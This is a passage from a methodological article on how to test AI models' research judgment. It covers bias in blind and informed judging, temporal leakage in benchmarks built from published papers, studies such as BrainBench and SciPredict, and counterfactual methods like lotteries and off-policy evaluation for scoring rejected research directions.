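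The rewriter must not invent reasons that the researcher never gave. Asking the researcher for them months later is also risky. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth had people estimate the chances of various events. Afterwards, they remembered giving higher estimates than they actually had for events they believed had happened. If the researcher didn't write down any reasons at the time, the lab should leave reasons out of both suggestions. It can then test the disguise by asking judges to guess which suggestion came from a person. The disguise has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

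Each judge model should see every pair of suggestions twice, in separate sessions, with the order swapped the second time. If the verdict changes with the order, the lab can count the pair as half a win for each side. It should also report how often this happened, since frequent reversals mean the judge has no firm preference.

After collecting the blind verdicts, the lab should collect a second set from judges who see how the project turned out. The difference between the two win rates shows how much knowing the outcome changed the verdicts. If a model wins 71 of 129 detours (55%) under blind judging and 83 (64%) under informed judging, knowing the outcome raised its win rate by nine percentage points. If 16 verdicts changed in the model's favor and four changed against it, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the increase.

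The same person should not give both sets of verdicts. Baron and Hershey's participants rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. The outcome's effect on ratings in the heart surgery cases was 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations, smaller than Aiyer and colleagues found when each person saw a single version. A lab that asks the same people twice could therefore conclude that its judges are nearly unbiased when they are just being consistent. Using a separate group of people for each set avoids this, as does starting a new session when the judge is a model.

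Part of the difference between blind and informed verdicts is still legitimate learning from the result. To isolate outcome bias, a lab can borrow Fischhoff's false endings. Some judges would read that the researcher's step succeeded and others that it failed, with everything before the decision identical. Both groups would rate how sound the choice was given what the researcher knew. If the record contains everything the researcher knew, any gap between the groups' average ratings beyond chance is bias. With about 27 independent ratings of each version, the lab would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.77 standard deviations, the low end of what Aiyer and colleagues found. Writing plausible false endings takes some effort, and the lab should tell human judges about them afterwards.

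Blinding is sometimes impossible, for example when everyone with the right expertise already knows how the project ended. The lab can then ask each judge, before rating a step, to explain how it might have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff found that considering the opposite result reduced hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it. Munnich and colleagues had all their participants explain an alternative result, and suspect this is why they found so little bias.

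The judge should give only one or two reasons. Munnich and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanna and colleagues (2002) on the same war in Nepal, in which people who had to produce two thoughts about an alternative outcome came to see it as more likely. Those who had to produce ten saw it as less likely, apparently because they struggled to think of so many.

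## Testing on published research without giving away the answer

Blinding the judge does little good if the model being tested already has access to the result. This is a constant risk in retrospective benchmarks, because their questions come from published research.

Researchers keep building tests from published papers because the alternative is slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test of a forecaster as asking about events that haven't happened yet and then waiting, possibly for years. With research ideas, someone also has to do the research. Wen and colleagues tested their system on a few unpublished ideas that had taken other researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out. Published papers already contain their results, and software can turn them into thousands of questions. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026),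 in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made 720,341 pairs of papers this way.

Forecasters call this kind of test a backtest. The model answers questions about the past as if the outcome were still unknown, and the score is meaningful only if the model had no information about the outcome.

### How the answer gets in

A model's training data can reveal whether training method A or B won, even if it doesn't include the paper that compared them. It may include later papers that routinely use B, or a forum thread where people complain about A. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the term "bridge data" for text written after the supposed forecast date but before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Bridge data can reveal an outcome even if it doesn't contain the benchmark question.

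Even a vague memory of the result can remove much of a model's squared error. Zhang and Stadie assume that the memory moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way from what it would otherwise have been to the truth. The remaining error is 1 − *w* times the original, so the squared error falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). If the model would have given B a 60% chance without the memory and B won, its squared error would be 0.4², or 0.16. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts this by three-quarters, to 0.04. On this account, leakage helps most on questions where the result surprised people and many later texts discussed it, which are also the questions where a high score would look most like good judgment.

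Many systems can search the web as well. To keep later information out of a backtest, researchers usually set the search engine to return only pages from before a given date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 393 forecasting questions with known answers. With Google's date filter on, 71% of the questions returned at least one page with major later information, and 41% returned a page that gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

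Site owners had often updated old pages. For example, the filter let through a 2017 missile database that listed launches up to 2023. Other old pages had a sidebar of current headlines, and some had the wrong date. A page can also reveal the answer by what it omits. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and includes no war shows that there was no war by 2024.

Similar problems arise with research papers and code. A preprint server may list a paper under the date of its first version but provide the text of a revision made a year later. A code repository from 2023 may now begin with links to the work that replaced it.

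To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong hints or the answer. The researchers chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer, so the difference shows how much leaks can change scores when they happen, not their average effect across all questions.

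Removing all the leaking pages is difficult. *OracleProto* (2026), a framework for testing forecasters, filters search results for later information. In an audit of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If leaks occur independently at that rate (1.37%), a system that reads 50 results per question would encounter at least one such fact on about half of its questions. Many of those facts would be irrelevant to the question. Even with a perfect filter, the search engine's ranking would still reflect what people care about today. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with the date restricted to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute.

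The choice or wording of a question can also give away its answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster given this question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until 2026, when she would have turned 100. They also found that even weak classifiers scored above 80% on one set of questions that a language model had generated from news reports.

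Papers give away the answer in a similar way, because researchers rarely publish a new method that lost to the old one. Anyone who can tell which idea is new can usually guess the winner. The new idea is easier to spot because a paper explains its own method at length and the older one in a sentence or two. To avoid this, Wen and colleagues summarized each older idea from the paper that had introduced it.

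### Predicting which idea worked

Each question in Wen and colleagues' test set pairs two ideas from the same conference paper, and the correct answer is the idea that performed better on most of the paper's benchmarks. At least one idea in each pair appeared after June 1, 2024, the training cutoff of their base model, GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search only for papers from before that date.

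On the 45 pairs that the experts also answered, the system got 29 right (64.4%), against 22 (48.9%) for the majority vote and 27 (60.0%) for the best performers. It therefore beat the best performers by only two questions. Its lead over the majority vote was about 16 percentage points, but if we treat the scores as separate samples, the margin of error on that lead is about 20 points.

The result on all 1,585 pairs is much more reliable. The tuned system scored 77%, while GPT-4.1 without tuning scored about 52%. But the experts judged only the 45 pairs, which were deliberately chosen to be hard, so nobody knows how they would have done on the rest.

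Wen and colleagues tested whether the system relied on shortcuts. It was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous labs to the losing ideas did not mislead it. They also had a language model propose hundreds of features the system might rely on, such as more advanced mathematics, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. The system seems to rely on such features somewhat, but they don't explain most of its success.

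The unpublished ideas were the cleanest test because no text about their results existed online. The system got 21 of 33 pairs right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, so the system's score should also be checked against a rule that always picks the baseline. If the baseline won 21 of the 33 comparisons, that rule would have scored just as well.

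A high score on this benchmark shows that a model can pick the winner from two supplied ideas that were both good enough to appear in a paper. Like any test built on published work, it includes few of the ideas that researchers abandoned, which are the ones a lab would most like to avoid.

The 2026 successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, replaced the vote across benchmarks with results on individual leaderboards. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner in 77.1% of 869 test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5. No idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sets drew on the same leaderboards and years, so the model could have learned which kinds of method tended to win at the time. On 705 pairs from other fields, with results published in 2024 or later, the best tuned version scored 49%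 and GPT-5 46%.

The scoring rule makes those last scores, which look like coin flipping, hard to interpret. The model sees every pair twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if it picks the right idea both times. A model with no skill would score 25% if it guessed afresh each time and 50% if it always stuck to its first pick. A score of 49% could therefore come from a consistent model with no skill or an inconsistent one with some. GPT-5's 61.1% is ambiguous in the same way. If it answered consistently on 80% of the pairs, for example, it was right on 76% of those. Benchmarks that use this rule should report consistency next to accuracy, and any comparison with human experts should score them by the same rule.

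The tuned models transferred better to Wen and colleagues' test set, where the best scored 67.5% without retraining. Wen and colleagues' own system scored 77%. One of the tuned models had learned to justify its choices by calling an idea more recent, even when the descriptions contained no dates.

### BrainBench and what came after it

The best-known early claim that models predict results better than scientists comes from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 journal abstracts and made a second copy of each with altered findings, for example by reversing the direction of an effect. Models and neuroscientists then had to pick the original in each pair, a test called BrainBench. The 15 language models averaged 81.4%, while the 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Even those who rated themselves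 most expert on a given question reached 66.2%.

The researchers scored each version of the abstract by how probable its words were according to the model, and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, without asking it for a prediction. This score measures how well the findings fit the rest of the abstract, which was written after the findings were known. If an abstract opens by explaining why a brain region might suppress fear, a version in which the region increases fear will read oddly, even to someone who knows little neuroscience.

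Luo and colleagues found that the models performed much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, and took this as evidence that the models combine information from the background and methods. But the result fits the other explanation equally well, because a model also needs the rest of the abstract to detect a mismatch.

Later work strengthened this doubt. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), researchers trained small models on scientific text with the order reversed. A model with 124 million parameters matched the human experts on BrainBench, and one with 774 million beat them. The wording of the altered abstracts also matters. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the models' lead was smaller when GPT-4 had written them than when neuroscientists had.

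*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions of experiments instead of abstracts. Specialists took 405 experiments from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, described each setup and wrote questions about the outcome. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a written answer. Building the set took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000.

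Models scored between 14% and 26%, and human experts about 20%. The gap between models and experts was 18 points in the models' favor on BrainBench and roughly zero on this test. The scores themselves can't be compared directly, because guessing scores 50% on BrainBench. The tested models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The experts in SciPredict were also better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated how well each outcome could be predicted without running the experiment, and their accuracy rose from about 5% on those they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The experts' ability could matter more than average accuracy for choosing experiments, because a lab can skip an experiment only if it knows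 which predictions to trust.

### Using citations and journals as a proxy for success

Other benchmarks replace the measured result with a sign that the research community valued the work. Such signs are easy to collect, but it's less clear what a good score on these benchmarks means.

Tong and colleagues trained a model called Scientific Judge to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, given their titles, abstracts and dates. Their best version scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs, about the same as GPT-5.4, which scored 81.6% without special training. No human experts took the test.

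The study's leakage checks are better than most. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which came out after its training pairs ended, scoring 83.1%. The gains from training also held up on papers published after the base model's release and on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member. Famous names and remembered citation counts are therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

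The larger problem is that an abstract usually reports how well the method worked. Scientific Judge predicts how people will receive finished research, while a researcher choosing between two directions has no results to read. As Tong and colleagues acknowledge, some important papers also take a long time to be cited. The same delay affects studies that use citations to judge funded grants.

TastyBench, the test of ranking papers by citation speed, gives an idea of how much the abstract helps. It gives models the technical approach of 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, without the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all ranked these papers poorly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one.

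TastyBench was harder than Tong and colleagues' test in other ways. All 38 papers were on one narrow topic and had at least 20 citations, whereas Tong and colleagues paired papers whose citation counts differed widely. So the missing results may explain only part of the difference in performance. The failure is still informative because the papers dated from early 2024 and the models came out much later. Their training data probably included some of the papers and many of the works citing them, but this exposure didn't help much.

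Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations build up over years and depend on author networks and journal prestige. They use the journal as the ground truth instead. A model reads a short pitch with a paper's research question and theoretical framing, then predicts which of four tiers of journal published the paper. Random guessing would score 25%.

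In management research, Gong and colleagues' best tuned model placed 59.2% of 120 pitches correctly. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members got 41.6% right, excluding ties, and untuned frontier models averaged 31.1%. The articles behind the pitches all appeared after June 2025. Gong and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the commercial models had never seen them, but those models scored so low that leakage can't have helped them much.

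The tuned model had learned from 4,479 labeled examples, while the editors relied on their experience. Its score shows that journals' preferences follow patterns a model can learn from the research question alone, but not whether those preferences track good research. Journals also weigh methods and results, which the pitches leave out, so even an excellent judge of ideas would often guess the wrong tier. The pitches may also subtly leak the tier, because each one comes from the published article, whose framing the journal's editors and reviewers may have helped to improve.

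A model that proposes its own directions is harder to score because there is no fixed list of options. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. They then measured how well the proposals matched the papers people published in 2026, using how well those papers matched one another as a baseline. On ideas, the agents scored 18% of that baseline. They often arrived at the same problems as the human researchers but rarely at the same methods.

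Under this rule, a proposal that nobody pursued gets no credit, however good it is. Suppose a field has fifty equally promising directions and its researchers take up ten. A model that identifies promising directions perfectly, but can't predict which ones researchers will choose, would match only a fifth of the time. The human baseline doesn't fully correct for this, because researchers in one field read the same new papers and talk to one another during the year, and the agents could do neither. Llama 4 Scout, for example, matched more human ideas than any other model tested, yet reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings.

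Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without telling them which were which. On a 0–100 scale of expected success, the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. But the reviewers labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the blinding mostly failed, and a dislike of AI writing could explain some of the gap.

It can't easily explain another of their findings, though. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 for expected success, while those that matched one scored 54, even though reviewers recognized both kinds as AI-written equally often. This is modest evidence that the unmatched proposals really were weaker on average, since there were only 48 proposals of each kind. Individual unmatched proposals could still be good ideas that the field overlooked.

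### The AI co-scientist and the borrowed tails

A model can also propose something that scientists have already discovered but not yet published, which looks like an ideal test. The best-known case involves Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language models that generate, criticize and rank hypotheses.

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head, which holds its DNA, and usually a tail, which injects the DNA into a bacterium. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that build their own heads but have no tails. The team wanted to know how cf-PICIs could spread between species of bacteria. The university's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* reports the team's finding that cf-PICIs take tails from different kinds of phage, and that the tail determines which bacteria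 a cf-PICI can enter.

Before publishing their finding, the team put the question to the co-scientist. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the team's own account, reports that the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had confirmed by experiment. Live Science then covered the story under the headline *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*.

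The reason to take this seriously is that the answer can't have been in the training data. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the team had kept the result secret because of a pending patent. The system had only the research question, Dias da Costa's introduction and a list of references.

But those references included the team's own 2023 paper, which described how cf-PICIs take tails from phages, so the system had the main ingredient of the answer. It still had to infer that the tails could come from phages of other species. Penadés has said that everything had already been published, though in separate pieces.

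The remaining step may still have been a real contribution. In 2023 the researchers thought that cf-PICIs could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the elements can also pick up loose tails outside it. The system may have succeeded because it did not share the researchers' assumption. Such independence would be useful in a colleague, but finding this step is a much smaller achievement than solving the problem from nothing.

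The ten years and the two days also cover different work. The researchers had to come up with the hypothesis and then prove it in the laboratory, while the co-scientist only had to propose it. The people who asked the question already knew the answer, so unlike a scientist starting out, they knew that the question had a neat solution and which papers were relevant. The researchers also supplied the question, so the test did not check Dias da Costa's statement in Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that AI could "direct us to the most important questions".

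A fairer test would be easy to run. Someone could give the same question and reading list to microbiologists who had not heard the result and count how many suggested borrowed tails. Running the system again without the 2023 paper would show how much that paper contributed. The test would also need more than one case, because a single success is weak evidence without the number of questions on which the system failed. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing whom Horizons interviewed, called the study "more of a showcase paper".

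### Checking a benchmark for leaks

The easiest check is a question-only baseline, in which a model answers without the information it should need. For a benchmark of idea pairs, it might see only the two titles, or only the length of each description. For decision points from a lab's logs, it would see the two suggested steps but none of the project notes. If it still picks the winner 65% of the time, a score of 70% with all the information is much less impressive than it looks. Scores for simple rules such as "pick the newer idea" or "pick the baseline" belong in the same table as the models' scores.

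Memorization probes test whether a model recognizes the source. For each BrainBench abstract, Luo and colleagues compared how easily a model could predict the text with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If text is hard to compress but unusually easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorized it. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in BrainBench.

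Passing Luo and colleagues' memorization probe is weak evidence that a model had not seen the test items in training. For some models, they knew exactly what was in the training data, and passages that had been in it scored much like passages that had not. The probe catches famous texts that appear many times in the training data, but it can miss a paper that appears only once. A model trained from scratch on neuroscience papers that excluded the test items also beat the human experts, which is stronger evidence that memorization does not explain the result.

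Another probe is to give the model a paper's title and ask what the paper found. The model will guess some answers correctly because titles hint at results. A tester should therefore put the same questions to an older model that can't have seen the paper and compare the two models' accuracy.

**Results should date from after the model's release, not just after its stated cutoff.** Paleka and colleagues explain that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and that later fine-tuning data can contain newer facts. They asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. At first it mentioned no meeting, but it gave the correct date after they told it that its cutoff was November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had discussed a visit in October. Using the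 release date avoids this uncertainty, provided that the model can't search and the developer doesn't update it afterwards.

By that standard, some of the SciPredict questions are too old for the models that answered them, because the earliest papers date from April 2025 and the models came out late that year. A paper's relevant date is when it first appeared anywhere, since many machine learning papers circulate as preprints for months before a conference accepts them.

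When a benchmark spans the cutoff, scores can drop after it even without leakage, so a drop alone is not good evidence of leakage, though people often treat it as a sign. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs, so the answers could not have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. Models know more about the world near their cutoff than about the world a year later, which makes older questions easier.

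Leakage is also possible when a model scores equally well on old and new papers. Luo and colleagues found that models did no better on abstracts from January 2023 than on those from October, and Scientific Judge scored about the same on old and new papers. Leakage could still have raised the scores on the older papers if those questions happened to be harder. Zhang and Stadie prove that it's impossible to tell from scores alone, however many questions there are. If a model's average squared error before the cutoff is 0.15, its error without leakage could be anything from 0.15 to 1.

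They offer two solutions. One is to compare the model's error just before and just after its training cutoff. General knowledge should fade gradually, while memorized answers stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there suggests leakage. This test works less well if word of the results spread before publication, as it often does in research.

The other method is to add a second model whose training ended before any of the results appeared. Suppose the tested model scores 75% on papers from before its cutoff and 65% on later ones, a drop of 10 points. The older model, which can't have seen the results of either group, scores 60% and 56%, a drop of 4. Those 4 points reflect differences between the two groups of papers, so leakage accounts for the other 6, and the tested model's adjusted score on the earlier papers is 69%. The estimate assumes that, without leakage, both models' scores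 would change by the same amount between the groups. If the older model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method will overstate the leakage.

Zhang and Stadie applied such methods to frontier models and found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five models whose raw scores had looked suspicious. Their questions were about world events, so research benchmarks need to be checked separately. But a drop in scores after the cutoff isn't enough to dismiss a result.

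Testing on unpublished results is still the strongest protection against leakage through training data and search. Such results are scarce, which is why Wen and colleagues had only 33 pairs. The CRUX evaluations, covered later, also draw on unpublished projects. Labs have many more unpublished results in their own records, including failures that never reach a journal. To use them, labs would need to keep those records out of the training data and have the questions written by someone who doesn't know how the projects turned out.

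## Finding out what the rejected direction would have produced

When a lab turns its unpublished projects into test questions, its records usually contain no result for the direction it rejected.

Statisticians call the result a lab would get by pursuing direction *d* the potential outcome *Y*(*d*). When a researcher chose training method A and an AI model picks B, the model chose better if *Y*(B) is higher than *Y*(A). But the lab pursued A, so it observes only *Y*(A).

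This notation assumes that a direction's result doesn't depend on who chose it, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. The assumption is doubtful in research, because people may work harder on their own ideas and give up on someone else's at the first bug. A careful test would have a third person carry out each direction without knowing who proposed it.

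### Bail decisions and research decisions

The best-known examples of selective labels come from bail hearings. A judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. The court finds out whether defendants return for their hearing only if they are released, so an algorithm that would have released a jailed defendant can't be scored on that case. The released defendants are also a poor guide to the jailed ones, since the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

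*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with a method called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90% of defendants, a strict one releases 80%, and the court assigns cases to them roughly at random. The algorithm jails the riskiest of the defendants the lenient judge released, until its release rate is also 80%. Because the lenient judge released all of these defendants, the court knows which ones missed their hearings. If a smaller share of those the algorithm would release missed their hearings than of those the strict judge released, the algorithm chose better whom to jail.

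Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, also used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In their simulations, an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. They warn that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as racial inequities. A researcher may likewise choose the method with the lower expected exam score because the lab would learn more from it.

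Contraction could work where managers approve or refuse requests for computing time. Suppose a lenient manager approves 80 of 100 requests. A strict manager approves 60 of 100 similar requests, and 33 of those 60 succeed. An AI model then removes 20 of the 80 requests the lenient manager approved. If 37 of the remaining 60 succeeded, the model and the lenient manager together chose better than the strict manager. That result can't be credited entirely to the model, because the lenient manager had already refused 20 requests.

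A choice between research directions A and B is harder to evaluate than a bail decision. A defendant in jail can't miss a hearing, so only the result of releasing them can be unknown. In research, the result of either direction could be unknown, and whenever the model disagrees with the researcher, the unknown result is that of the direction the model chose.

One option is to calculate the best and worst cases, as D'Amour describes for loan decisions. Suppose a log contains 100 decisions, and the model agrees with the researcher on 70. On the other 30, the researcher's direction succeeded 12 times. The model's picks could have succeeded anywhere from 0 to 30 times, so its overall success rate is between 12 percentage points below the researcher's and 18 above. This range is always as wide as the share of decisions on which the two disagree. It also always includes zero, because the model's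 untried picks could have done exactly as well as the researcher's. Without further assumptions, a log of one researcher's choices, however long, can't show that a model chooses better.

D'Amour's article discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on trials that randomize whether human decision-makers get advice from an AI system. A lab could run such a trial by giving its researchers the model's advice on a random half of their decisions and comparing the average results. This would show whether the advice helps, without anyone having to estimate what the rejected directions would have produced. It wouldn't show how well the model would do alone, because researchers can ignore advice. But it would narrow the range of possible values for the model's performance alone, since researchers who got advice would probably try some directions that the others wouldn't.

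### Running the rejected direction

The most direct method is to run both directions. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea and earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per project, not counting computing costs. At that rate, running both directions at 200 decision points would cost over $1 million.

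Much of this would be wasted. The model's average advantage over the expert is

(1/*n*)·Σ [*Y*(model's pick) − *Y*(expert's pick)],

and every decision on which they agree adds exactly zero to the sum. If they agree on 140 of the 200 decisions, the lab needs both results only for the other 60, which brings the cost down to about $320,000. If it has already run the expert's picks, it needs only 60 more projects, for about $160,000.

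The lab then has to report how often the model and the experts disagreed. If the model's picks succeed ten percentage points more often than the experts' when they disagree, and they disagree on 30% of decisions, the model's advantage across all decisions is only three points.

Running the rejected direction later can give it an unfair advantage. While working on the chosen direction, the researcher may have cleaned the data and fixed bugs that would also have slowed down the rejected one. Both directions should start from the same saved copy of the project, with the same budget, and the people working on one should not see the results of the other. This is much easier when AI agents do the work, because a lab can restart an agent from the same point repeatedly.

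### Letting a lottery choose

If the lab doesn't have the resources to run both directions, it can run one at each decision point and flip a coin to choose which. Some research funders already use lotteries to choose between similar applications. The lab runs no extra projects this way, but it will sometimes pursue a direction that its own researcher thinks is worse.

Let *p* be the probability that the lottery selects a chooser's pick, and let *Y* be the result of the direction the lab ran. The average result the chooser would have achieved over *n* decisions is then approximately

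(1/*n*)·Σ 1[pick = direction run]·*Y*/*p*,

where 1[…] is 1 if the lab ran the chooser's pick and 0 otherwise. With a fair coin, the lab runs about half of the chooser's picks, so each result counts double to make up for the missing half.

Suppose a coin flip decides which direction the lab runs in each of 200 pairs, and *Y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The lab runs the model's pick 104 times, with 47 successes, and the expert's pick 98 times, with 40 successes. The estimate is 47 × 2/200 = 0.47 for the model and 40 × 2/200 = 0.40 for the expert. The two counts add up to more than 200 because the model and the expert sometimes agreed, and a run of their shared pick counts for both.

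Over a third of the model's seven-point lead came from chance in the coin flips. The coin selected the model's pick 104 times instead of the expected 100, and the formula counts the successes from those extra runs in the model's favor. Dividing by the actual number of runs gives 45% for the model and 41% for the expert.

Luck also affects which projects succeed. Suppose the model and the expert agreed on 80 of the pairs, and the lab ran their shared pick in 41 of these, with 20 successes. In the 120 pairs where they disagreed, the model's picks then succeeded 27 times out of 63 (43%) and the expert's 20 times out of 57 (35%). The margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so the expert could still be the better chooser.

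Choosing by coin flip also wasted 39 runs on directions that neither the model nor the expert wanted. It's better to flip the coin only when they disagree and to run the shared pick when they agree.

The lottery can use unequal odds. A lab that trusts its researchers could run their pick 80% of the time and the model's 20%, using *p* = 0.8 for the researchers' picks and *p* = 0.2 for the model's. For the same number of disagreements, the margin of error would be only about a quarter wider than with even odds. At 95% to 5%, it would be more than twice as wide.

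### Reweighting choices from old records

A lab can apply the same formula to its old records if it knows how likely each choice was at the time. This is called off-policy evaluation, and online companies use it to estimate how a new recommendation system would have performed, based on data collected with the old one.

This method suits choices by AI agents well because a lab can restart an agent from the same point a hundred times and count how often it picks each direction. Human researchers don't record how likely they were to pick each direction, so the lab would have to estimate this from similar decisions. If researchers chose methods like B only when they had some unrecorded reason to expect success, B's logged results will be better than those the model could have got by choosing B more often.

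The method fails when *p* is zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that the estimate is then off by the expected result of the options that the old system never chose, weighted by how often the new one would choose them. Suppose a model's picks would succeed half the time, but 30% of them are directions that nobody in the lab ever tries. If half of those would also succeed, the formula gives a success rate of 35% instead of 50%, because it counts each untried direction as a failure.

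This can also work in the model's favor. If the lab scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1, the untried directions count as successes, and the success rate estimated from the same log is 65%. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0 in which a bad system averages −0.7 and a good one −0.1. If the bad system makes 60% of its choices where there is no data, it can appear to do as well as the good one, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

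This problem is probably common with human experts, who tend to make the same choice in the same situation. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) reports that existing estimators fail badly when the old system always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that standard corrections for biased samples often don't work on selective labels, even when the records include everything relevant. If every experienced researcher avoids a certain kind of experiment, there are no results from that kind of experiment to give extra weight to.

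An estimate can have a small margin of error and still have this problem. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the log contains none of the new system's choices. The estimate is then always zero, so it has no variance, but it contains no information about the new system.

Sachdeva and colleagues examine three remedies that they developed for training new systems. The first limits the new system to options that the old one sometimes chose. In a test of research judgment, this would exclude the model's most original picks. The second predicts the missing results from similar cases, so it is only as good as those predictions. The third considers only systems that rarely choose untried options, and it worked particularly well in their experiments. A lab testing a single model can at least report how often that model's picks fall outside the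 log.

Fixed approval rules sometimes create a natural comparison between approved and rejected proposals. A lab might approve every experiment that its reviewers score at 7 or above. Proposals that score 6.9 and 7.1 are probably about equally good, but the lab runs only the latter. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) develops an estimator that uses such borderline cases, though the lab can't learn much from it about proposals that scored 3.

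### How much a single run can show

Running both directions once still leaves a noise ceiling on a judge's measured accuracy, because the better direction can lose a single comparison by chance. If the better direction would win 70% of reruns, a judge that always picks it would score 70% on average.

Luck also narrows the differences between imperfect judges. If a judge picks the better direction with probability *a*, and the better direction wins a share *q* of reruns, the judge matches the label with probability

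*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

When *q* is 70%, a model that picks the better direction 80% of the time scores 62%, and an expert who picks it 70% of the time scores 58%. Noise shrinks a ten-point difference in judgment to four points. At the same *q*, a score of 60% means that the judge picked the better direction 75% of the time.

If the lab runs both methods three times and labels the one that wins at least two comparisons as better, a perfect judge's score rises from 70% to 78%. With five comparisons, it rises to 84%.

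A lab can estimate the ceiling without knowing which directions are better. It runs a sample of its pairs twice and counts how often the same direction wins both times. If the ceiling is *q*, the expected share is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², so 58% agreement implies a ceiling of 70%. This calculation somewhat overstates the average ceiling when some decisions are much closer than others.

In the lottery, luck widens the margin of error on the difference in average results but doesn't shrink the difference itself. This is a good reason to report average results along with the share of correct picks.

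### Taste-Bench

Pan and colleagues looked for decisions with two known results in the records of 2,677 attempts at software engineering tasks and 1,132 attempts at AI research tasks. They built questions in two ways.

Parallel questions pair an attempt that did well with one that did badly on the same task. For example, two agents had to repair a language model with a corrupted embedding matrix, the table that turns words into numbers. The damage had raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from about 2.55 to 10.5. One agent retrained only that matrix and reached a loss of 7.38. The other rescaled it by different amounts and got no lower than 10.15. The respondent sees the work up to the point where the attempts diverged and judges which direction is better.

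Each detour question comes from a single attempt in which an agent tries something, runs into a failure and then finishes the task another way. A model sees only what came before the wrong turn and has to choose between the abandoned direction and the one that worked.

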